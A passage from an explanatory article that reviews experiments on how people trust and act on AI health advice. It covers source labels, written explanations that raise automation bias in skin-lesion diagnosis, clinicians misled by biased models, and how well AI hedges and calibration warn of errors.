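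GPT-3 is also far behind current models, so its 44% rate of low-accuracy answers is weak evidence about chatbots in 2026. Shekar and colleagues argue that the problem will persist with newer models because they can still produce false statements that sound right. That is plausible, since a better model makes fewer errors but may word them at least as convincingly. Researchers would still need to run an experiment with a newer model's errors to find out whether people catch more or fewer of them.

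The third experiment used labels again, and participants read that all the answers they saw came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the true source. The labels had little effect on most ratings. The clearest exception was trust in the accurate AI answers, which was higher when participants believed a doctor had written them than under either of the other labels. For inaccurate AI answers, the label did not reliably affect trust.

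Shekar and colleagues conclude that a good answer and a respected source reinforce each other, which would mean that a doctor's name doesn't make bad answers more convincing. But a clear effect for accurate answers and an unclear one for inaccurate answers don't establish that the two effects differ. With only about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on the inaccurate answers.

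### Separating the author from the label

The third experiment used one model's short answers and few people per label. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) combined true authors and labels more systematically in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*. They took 75 health questions already answered by human professionals and had GPT-4 answer them at similar length. Two researchers checked GPT-4's answers against the human ones and kept only those they both accepted.

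In an online survey, 142 people each read six answers, either all by professionals or all by GPT-4. The researchers labeled three of the answers "human professionals" and three "AI", regardless of who wrote them. Participants rated each answer on 13 statements about trust, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 5.

| Who wrote the text | Human label | AI label | Both labels |
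| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 | 3.89 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 | 3.97 |
| Both authors | 4.04 | 3.82 | |

GPT-4's text scored 0.08 points higher than the professionals' text, and text labeled as AI scored 0.22 points lower than text labeled as human. GPT-4's text with a human label scored highest, and the professionals' text with an AI label scored lowest. A 0.08-point difference between two groups of this size would be weak evidence on its own, but other results are in the same direction.

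In Sun and colleagues' laboratory study, 40 people read both GPT-4's and human-written texts. The text itself made more difference than the label. GPT-4's text scored 0.23 points higher than the human text, while text labeled as AI-written scored 0.13 points lower than text labeled as human-written. The label had about the same effect whoever had written the text. Sun and colleagues suggest that the contrast in writing was more noticeable because participants could compare the two kinds of text.

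*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger experiment, which surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Respondents read replies to three messages like those a patient might send to a clinic: a request for a repeat prescription, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote one reply to each message. GPT-3.5 wrote another, which physicians checked and barely changed. The researchers presented each reply as the clinician's, as an AI's, or without saying who wrote it.

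On a 5-point scale, respondents were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the clinician's, regardless of who they believed had written them. Telling them that an AI rather than the clinician had written a reply lowered their satisfaction by 0.13 points. As in Sun and colleagues' laboratory study, the researchers found no sign that the effect of the label depended on the true author. The study had many respondents, but the preference for AI text was measured on only three pairs of replies, so different physicians might have narrowed the gap.

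People can prefer an AI's text and still mark down any answer labeled as AI-written, because they can judge an answer both by what it says and by who they believe wrote it. When they know who wrote each answer, whether they rate the AI's higher than the doctor's depends on whether their preference for its text outweighs their dislike of its label.

| | Effect of AI text | Effect of AI label | AI text labelled "AI", compared with human text labelled "human" |
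| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues, survey (trust) | +0.08 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Sun and colleagues, laboratory (trust) | +0.23 | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Cavalier and colleagues (satisfaction) | +0.30 | −0.13 | about +0.17 |

The last column shows how the answers compare with truthful labels. The figure for Cavalier and colleagues is an estimate, the sum of their two effects. People trusted the professionals more in the survey but preferred the AI in the other two experiments, so neither effect is consistently larger. All these differences are small. In the Duke experiment, 78% of the ratings expressed satisfaction even when respondents read that an AI had written the reply.

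Cavalier and colleagues also found that respondents rated replies with no stated author about the same as replies labelled as the clinician's. People may assume that a person wrote a message unless they are told otherwise. If so, raters in an unlabelled comparison don't mark an AI's answer down for coming from an AI. People who open a chatbot know what they are using, so unlabelled comparisons probably overstate how well people rate AI advice in everyday use.

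### What people like about the text

In most of these comparisons, AI answers differ from doctors' answers in several ways at once, most obviously in length. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024), people rated their satisfaction with AI replies at an average of 3.96 out of 5, and with clinicians' replies at 3.05. The AI's replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' 254. Longer replies were associated with higher satisfaction among the clinicians' replies but not among the AI's. This suggests that people dislike very short answers, and that extra words add little once an answer is long enough.

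Length can't fully explain this preference, though. People also preferred the AI's text when Sun and colleagues matched the answers for length, and in Shekar and colleagues' study, where the AI's answers were no longer than the doctors'.

Completeness may matter more. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025), patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery separately for completeness, empathy and clarity. The AI scored 1.1 points higher than physicians for completeness (4.5 against 3.4) and 0.9 higher for empathy, but only 0.2 higher for clarity. Physicians already scored 4.6 out of 5 for clarity, so there was little room for a larger gap.

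The right answer can seem incomplete to a patient. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (2026) found that physicians' first replies were often a series of questions, while chatbots tended to list possible explanations in order of likelihood. The nurse in the headache example needed to ask how fast the pain had come on before she could give safe advice, but someone rating her first message for completeness might well have preferred a chatbot's list of six kinds of headache.

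Tone probably contributes too. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a meta-analysis, puts the AI's average advantage in empathy at about one standard deviation. With an advantage that large, a randomly chosen AI reply would seem more empathetic than a randomly chosen physician's reply about 76% of the time.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025) examined the content of the replies. ChatGPT's replies included more validation of the patient's feelings and more praise for seeking help, were less directive, and seemed less hurried. Participants also trusted them more. They found replies most empathetic when ChatGPT had written them but the label named a physician. This combination also scored highest for trust in Sun and colleagues' survey.

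The evidence on ease of reading is mixed. Some of Sun and colleagues' participants said that AI used simpler words, but the 2026 comparison of physicians and chatbots found the chatbots' replies harder to read. In Shekar and colleagues' study, the doctors' and the AI's answers showed no reliable difference on a readability formula. However, participants in the second experiment rated their understanding of the doctors' replies at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for accurate AI answers and 4.48 for inaccurate ones.

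The formula may have missed what bothered people, because it uses the length of words and sentences and can't detect spelling mistakes or muddled grammar. One doctor's reply, about taping fingers to prevent injury, misspelled "circulation" and left a bracket open. Mistakes like these could lower trust in sound advice.

Three of the 13 statements in Sun and colleagues' trust score are about whether the text is clearly structured and easy to read and understand. If GPT-4's text scored about 0.35 points higher on those three and no higher on the other ten, that would explain the 0.08-point gap in the survey. Readability is a less likely explanation for the laboratory result, because those three ratings would have had to be a full point higher.

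People don't always prefer the AI's text, and their preference seems to depend on the kind of question. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025) compared chatbot and physician replies to people with cancer. On patient-education questions, a panel of patients found the chatbot's replies as complete and trustworthy as the physicians'. On medical decisions, the panel rated the chatbot's replies only slightly trustworthy or not trustworthy at all in 49% of its ratings, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies. A chatbot may explain a disease well in general but give too little guidance on what a particular patient should do next.

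### How to isolate fluency

Fluency is how smooth, complete and well worded an answer is, regardless of whether it is correct. None of these comparisons isolates its effect, because the AI's and the doctors' answers also made different medical claims. People who preferred the AI's answers may have been responding to better information as well as better writing.

In a cleaner experiment, researchers would take one set of medical recommendations, half right and half wrong, and write a polished and a rough version of each. Physicians who didn't know the study's purpose would confirm that both versions made the same claims. Participants would give their own answer, read one version with the same source label for everyone, and then answer again. Other versions could be longer or warmer without changing the recommendation.

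The most important result would be whether polish changed people's response to right and wrong advice by different amounts. Suppose it made them 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. If the AI was right in 70 of 100 disagreements, people would accept seven more right answers and three more wrong ones, so they would make four more correct decisions. If the AI was right in only 30, they would make four fewer correct decisions.

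## How an AI's written explanation changes decisions about skin lesions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, came close to that design. They showed people diagnoses from the same AI, with or without a written explanation, and measured how often they answered correctly before and after seeing the diagnoses. Some of the AI's diagnoses were wrong, as that design requires.

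The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026. The figures below come from the preprint. A news report on the published version, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same main results.

### Four kinds of help

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. They first took a short tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a list of warning signs that includes asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours, and practised on two examples. The researchers chose each person's images so that the AI was right on 10 of the 12 (83.3%), close to its real accuracy.

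The AI was an image classifier trained to tell melanomas from moles. Participants saw its verdict in one of four forms:

- a bare verdict, with the AI's level of confidence in it
- a verdict with a heat map, which marked the parts of the image that contributed most to it
- a verdict with three similar images that had the same diagnosis
- a verdict with a written explanation, a few short points on why the image fitted the diagnosis

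A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it each photograph with the classifier's verdict and told it to explain the verdict briefly to a layperson, using only signs it was certain of. GPT-4V made no diagnosis of its own, and its text didn't describe how the classifier had reached the verdict. When the verdict was wrong, GPT-4V gave reasons for the wrong answer.

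The experiment also varied when participants saw the AI's output. The person-first groups answered alone, then answered again after seeing the output. The AI-first groups answered with the image and the output in front of them, then reconsidered with the output hidden. Four forms of help and two orders made eight groups of about 78 people each. Only the person-first groups answered before seeing the output, so the before-and-after figures presumably come from about half the participants.

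### How laypeople's answers changed

Laypeople got 69.7% of the images right on their own and 75.8% with the AI. Nearly all of the improvement was on harmless moles, which they identified correctly about 11 percentage points more often, so they raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each form of help.

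| Form of help | All images | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare verdict | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The forms of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. We would expect this if explanations make people follow the AI more often without making them much better at judging its advice. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it properly.

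The evidence that written explanations have a different effect from a bare verdict is fairly weak, though. Neither the extra 4.8-point gain when the AI was right nor the extra 6.5-point loss when it was wrong was statistically significant on its own. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with a written explanation (13.4 plus 21.1) and 23.2 with a bare verdict. That 11.3-point difference was significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 22, so the true difference could be large or very small.

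The losses in the table are bigger than the gains. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a wrong verdict hurts people's performance more than a right one helps it (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). But people also had more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. They got about 70% of the images right alone, so a right verdict contradicted only about 30% of their first answers, while a wrong one contradicted about 70%.

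We can use this to estimate how often people switched to the AI's verdict, if we assume that on their own they were equally accurate on the images the AI got right and the ones it got wrong. With a written explanation, they switched in a net 44% of cases where they had disagreed with a right verdict (13.4 out of 30.3) and 30% of cases where they had disagreed with a wrong one (21.1 out of 69.7). With the bare verdict, the rates were 28% and 21%. On these estimates, people switched somewhat more often when the AI was right with either form of help, and the written explanation raised both switching rates by about half.

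The images that fooled the AI were probably harder for people too, in which case people were less selective about following its verdicts than this suggests. If people would have got only about 40% of those images right without the AI, they switched to its wrong verdicts about as readily as to its right ones.

### When a written explanation is worth having

Whether a written explanation is better than a bare verdict depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects in the table stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the written explanation would add 4.8 points each time the AI was right and cost 6.5 each time it was wrong. With *p* as the proportion of verdicts that are right, the written explanation does better when

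4.8 × *p* > 6.5 × (1 − *p*)

which is when *p* is above 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. The next table applies the same effects to AIs of different accuracy. Each figure is the change in points from the 69.7% that people scored alone.

| How often the AI is right | Bare verdict | Written explanation | Always following the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 | −19.7 |
| 58% | −1.1 | −1.1 | −11.7 |
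| 75% | +2.8 | +4.8 | +5.3 |
| 83.3% (the AI in the experiment) | +4.8 | +7.7 | +13.6 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 | +25.3 |

When the AI is right 58% of the time, people do equally well with a written explanation or a bare verdict, but slightly worse than they would with no AI. The explanation starts to help when the AI is right about 61% of the time, and the bare verdict at about 63%.

The 58% figure is a rough guide, because it depends on two differences, neither of which was reliable on its own. People might also follow an AI less often if they noticed it making many mistakes. The calculation also weights all errors equally, although most of the errors the AI prevented were false alarms, which are less harmful than a missed melanoma. If we count each error the explanation causes as three times as bad as each one it prevents, the threshold rises to about 80%.

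The last column shows that people relied on the AI too little overall, even though its errors misled them. They averaged 75.8% with its help, but would have scored 83.3% by always following it. If we again assume that people alone were equally good at both kinds of image, those who saw written explanations rejected about 1.7 of the 10 right verdicts and accepted about 1 of the 2 wrong ones, so under-reliance would have caused more of their errors than over-reliance.

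Participants' reluctance to follow the AI would hurt their accuracy more if the AI were better. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people who responded as these participants did would score about 81%, roughly 14 points lower than if they always followed it. With an AI that was right half the time, they would score about 16 points higher than if they always followed it.

People could in principle beat the AI's 83.3% by overruling it only where it was weak. Xu and colleagues found that the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but worse when an image contained something atypical or unexpected. But a layperson may find it hard to tell which kind of image they are looking at.

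### Poor explanations and accurate ones can both mislead

Three dermatologists graded the heat maps, similar images and written explanations for correctness and usefulness on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers classed an explanation as low quality if its average on either scale was below 3. The dermatologists agreed with one another only moderately, so some explanations may be in the wrong class.

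When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, laypeople gained about 9 points more from written explanations than from similar images, and about 11 points more than from heat maps. When the explanations were good, the three forms did not differ reliably. Poor content seems to have weakened text less than it weakened pictures. Zewe reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, but the preprint supports a narrower claim because it compares poor text with poor images rather than with good text.

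Even highly graded explanations misled people when the AI's verdict was wrong, and written ones lowered laypeople's accuracy by 12 points more than heat maps did. This can happen because a text can describe an image accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease, but it often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

In one example, the photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks unusual but isn't cancer. The classifier labeled it melanoma, and the explanation given was that its two halves didn't match. Participants had just learned from the tutorial that asymmetry is a warning sign. Someone who checked the photograph would have seen a somewhat lopsided mole and might reasonably have taken that as confirmation. To reject the diagnosis, they would have needed to know how often harmless moles are also asymmetrical.

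When the AI was wrong, written explanations also left laypeople's confidence less well matched to their accuracy than other kinds of help did. Someone who feels surer of a wrong answer sees less reason to seek a second opinion.

Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades because it takes less effort to use. People have to interpret a heat map and compare similar images for themselves, while a written explanation connects what they see to a conclusion. Naming a feature such as an "irregular border" may also change how they see an ambiguous edge. The experiment didn't test either idea.

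The study didn't isolate the effect of fluency either. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, attributes the results to the fluency of the AI's text. But the group shown only the AI's verdict never saw the medical claims in the explanations, so the content differed as well as the wording, as it did in the comparisons with doctors' answers.

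The instructions to GPT-4V may also have made its text unusually persuasive. They limited it to brief points and to signs it was certain of, so the explanations had few caveats. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the tone more confident, and they recommend that tools for the public show how uncertain the AI is in each case.

### Seeing the AI's verdict first

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own might anchor on it, meaning they start from it and adjust too little. In the experiments described earlier, people who imagined visits to an eye doctor worried that the doctor might do this.

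In Xu and colleagues' experiments, whether people saw the AI's verdicts in the first round or later made no clear difference to their final accuracy. Laypeople in the AI-first groups did better in the first round, but only because the others didn't have the AI's help yet. Once everyone had seen the verdicts, accuracy differed between the two orders by half a point among laypeople and two points among physicians, and both differences were small enough to be chance.

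The researchers argue for asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice, mainly on the basis of a measure of deference. They called a participant deferential if the AI was also right on every image the participant got right. The share of deferential participants was higher when the AI's advice came first, by an average of 8.4 points among laypeople and by 19 points among physicians who read written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents the result for physicians as particularly strong deference. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the physicians' difference shrank to about 12 points and was not statistically significant. The differences among laypeople were not statistically significant either.

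The measure is also imperfect, because most laypeople saw only two images that the AI got wrong, and anyone who missed both counted as deferential, even if they had ignored the AI. Someone who ignored it and was right half the time would miss both in 25% of cases, compared with 9% for someone who was right 70% of the time. This makes it harder to interpret the study's finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate before they saw the AI's verdicts (65.8% against 72.5%). Less skilled people may well defer more, but the measure would classify more of them as deferential even if they didn't.

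Answering first is still a sensible precaution for someone using a chatbot, because it takes little effort and gives them their own answer to compare with the chatbot's. The evidence for doctors is more mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Seeing the AI's answer after forming their own may protect doctors from its mistakes, but may also make them less likely to accept its corrections.

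### Whether physicians were harder to mislead

The task was harder in Xu and colleagues' second experiment, in which 153 primary care physicians saw 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most images showed one of four conditions: eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a rare lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

The physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. Accuracy rose least with written explanations, by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points when the AI gave only its verdict, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any form of help.

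Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to the AI's errors. They argue that physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while laypeople use it to form an opinion in the first place. This is reasonable, but the accuracy figures don't establish it. The physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not fall by 21 points, as the laypeople's did. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician who would have been wrong anyway adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis. A better test would count how often physicians changed their answer to the AI's wrong one.

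The researchers tried to deal with the difference in difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But the measure of deference works poorly on a task this hard, because someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still get two given images both wrong in 78% of cases. The physicians' lower share could reflect better knowledge of skin disease as well as more resistance to bad advice.

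The physicians also left much of the AI's good advice unused. With its help, their first-choice diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, less than half the AI's own rate. When any of their three diagnoses could count, they were right about 60% of the time, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's answer but ranked another diagnosis first. In a clinic, that might be a sensible way to handle advice they couldn't verify from one photograph, but here it meant they relied on the AI too little.

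Written explanations may have helped physicians judge their own answers. Among physicians who read them, the more accurate ones tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.49), but without the AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08). When the AI was wrong, the explanations had the opposite effect on laypeople's confidence. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a test or refer the patient, so judging their own accuracy better could help even if their first diagnosis is no better.

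### Experiments in which clinicians were misled

Other experiments give less reason to think that medical training protects people from bad AI advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time, which was high enough for bad advice to lower their scores substantially.

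A reasonably accurate AI raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points without an explanation and by 4.4 points with a heat map. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps didn't help the clinicians regain that accuracy, even when they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. The clinicians knew enough medicine to see that bone density isn't a sign of pneumonia, but they may not have understood the heat maps.

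Medical students also seem vulnerable to misleading text. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence was also not a guide to which of their answers were right. But laypeople in Xu and colleagues' experiment did benefit from correct explanations, so it isn't clear that good explanations generally have less effect than bad ones.

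AI advice can also mislead physicians when it comes without an explanation. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. But in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned the outcome after each decision, so they could have discovered that the labels were meaningless. They generally trusted the labels anyway. In a second experiment, the physicians failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

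The disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians had no medical knowledge to check the AI against. Their result is therefore compatible with Xu and colleagues' view that knowledge protects experts. It also shows how acting on a wrong label can make the label look right, because doctors who give a drug less often to patients they expect not to respond will see fewer recoveries in that group.

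The form of the explanation matters for experts too. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the radiologists who saw this advice followed GPT-4's top diagnosis. The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

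| Form of advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when the diagnosis was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group, and they followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who saw little or no explanation. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were no more accurate than radiologists working alone, and they followed most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. The list and the step-by-step reasoning were both about 200 words long, so length doesn't explain the difference.

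Part of the advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 65% when it produced a list. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which all three forms were equally right or wrong, but that removed many of the cases where advice could have made a difference. The groups also saw wrong diagnoses on different cases, and only four of the 20 step-by-step diagnoses were wrong, so the 30% in the table is a rough figure.

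Specialists may also benefit when an AI explains its verdicts on skin lesions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's verdicts alone and 82.7% when it also explained them. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, even the radiologists who saw the best form of explanation were less accurate on average than GPT-4 alone.

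## What happens when an AI says it is unsure

In the skin-lesion experiment, laypeople who were given written explanations tended to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", signals that the adviser may be wrong and should make people follow the AI less often. That helps only if the advice they stop following is mostly wrong.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it hedges on all 100, the hedges don't help readers tell which 20 to doubt. Now suppose it hedges on 15 of its 20 errors and 8 of its 80 correct answers. Then 8 of the 23 hedged answers are right (35%), compared with 72 of the 77 unhedged answers (94%). A reader can accept the unhedged answers and look up the rest.

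If looking up an answer always gives the right one, a reader who looks up the 23 hedged answers corrects 15 errors and ends up with 95 right. If the AI hedges on everything, the reader has to choose 23 answers at random, which corrects only four or five errors and leaves about 85 right. The AI is equally accurate in both cases but differs in calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is correct.

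### How well AI models place their hedges

Real models hedge much less usefully than this. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedged without being asked to. They hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The published figures imply that the models got about 44% of the questions wrong, so the questions were hard for them. The table applies the same hedging rates to the AI that is right 80 times in 100.

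| How the AI hedges | Hedged answers | Share of hedged answers that are right | Share of other answers that are right | Total right if the reader looks up every hedged answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | – | 80% | 80 |
| On 15 errors and 8 correct answers | 23 | 35% | 94% | 95 |
| At the rates measured in real models | 14 | 64% | 83% | 85 |

At the real rates, most hedged answers are right, so a reader who rejected them all would lose about nine right answers to avoid five wrong ones. Checking the hedged answers is still worthwhile, but it misses the 15 errors among the unhedged ones.

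The models also rarely mentioned missing information. Some questions in *Wrong with Confidence* left out what they referred to, and the models tried to answer 471 of these. They stated an assumption or pointed out the gap in only 27 cases (5.7%). The chatbot that recommended aspirin for a life-threatening headache made a similar mistake.

Models also seem to be overconfident on medical questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* cites research in which models expressed high confidence whether or not they were correct. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient with a serious symptom might therefore learn less about the odds than someone calmly asking about a minor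 one. Some of this research used models now several generations old, so current models could do better.

### Hedges placed at random

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how people respond to hedges. The researchers asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer and that a quick web search wouldn't settle. Participants could use any source they liked, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and four of the eight were right.

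One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge in half the answers. The second group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the third saw impersonal ones, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

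| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made a statistically significant difference on all four measures, but impersonal hedges made no significant difference on any of them. Neither kind changed people's average confidence in their own final answers.

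The hedges were random, so they probably improved accuracy by sending people to a more reliable source. The AI was right only half the time, while people without it got 74% right, mostly by searching the web. They searched for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. However, the overall amount of searching didn't differ reliably between the three groups with AI, and people didn't click the AI's own links more often when it hedged.

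Hedging also lowered agreement with correct AI answers. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so their accuracy figures also show how often people followed the AI's answers.

| | Right answers followed, unhedged | Right answers followed, hedged | Wrong answers followed, unhedged | Wrong answers followed, hedged |
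| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

A first-person hedge cost 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. An impersonal hedge cost 11.7 and gained 15.2. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, and these effects stay the same at other levels of accuracy, a random first-person hedge helps when

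3.0 × *p* < 8.4 × (1 − *p*)

which is when *p* is below about 74%. For an impersonal hedge, the limit is about 57%. An AI that was right 80% of the time would therefore do slightly more harm than good by adding first-person hedges at random, and considerably more harm than good with impersonal ones. These limits are rough, because each comes from a split of the data that the researchers hadn't planned.

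First-person hedges also seem to have made people less likely to follow wrong answers that had no hedge. People who saw first-person hedges followed 56% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. The figure was also 67% in the group that saw impersonal hedges.

Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty. Among those who saw first-person wording such as "I'm not sure," 21% blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal wording such as "It's unclear." The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. First-person wording may therefore lower people's opinion of the whole system, while impersonal wording may only make them doubt that answer.

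This makes the choice of wording harder than the overall results suggest. First-person hedges worked better in this study, where people were better off trusting all of the AI's answers less. If an AI hedged mainly the answers that were likely to be wrong, impersonal wording might work better, because people should doubt those answers and keep relying on the others. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the AI at all, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them.

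The AI's wrong answers misled people even when it said it was unsure. On the questions it got wrong, participants who saw its hedged answer got about 50% right, compared with 65% for participants who had no AI.

### Hedges aimed at real errors

Kim and colleagues couldn't test the main promise of hedging, that it warns people when an AI is likely to be wrong, because their hedges didn't track errors. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared well-placed and badly placed hedges, though in a puzzle rather than a health decision. They showed 210 people in the UK recordings of someone who told an AI which pieces to place but couldn't see which ones it picked. The participants judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece and said whether they would accept the move. The AI was right on only 36% of the moves.

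| What the AI's message included | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original message only | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on real errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

The researchers used their knowledge of the correct piece to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People then accepted far fewer wrong moves and nearly as many right ones.

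No working AI could hedge this way, because doing so requires having the right answer in advance. For a realistic version, Poelitz and colleagues had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the estimates were spread widely enough. Of the moves hedged this way, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedge carried almost no information. People who saw these hedges were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw only the description, and may have been worse. For right moves that carried a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

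Poorly placed hedges helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differ because people in that experiment could look up the answer. In the puzzle study, participants could say they would ask the AI to explain but got no reply, so a hedge could only make them more or less willing to accept a move.

Hedging some answers might also make the unhedged errors more convincing, though the evidence for this is weak. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." In the puzzle study, acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62% when the hedges came from the model's own uncertainty, but fell from 51% to 37% when the hedges marked real errors. The researchers didn't test either change for statistical significance.

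The exact description may be the study's most practical idea. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without any hedging, because people could compare the piece with the instruction and spot a mismatch. A chatbot could do something similar by listing the facts behind its advice. If it told the man with the headache that it was assuming the pain began gradually, he would know what to correct.

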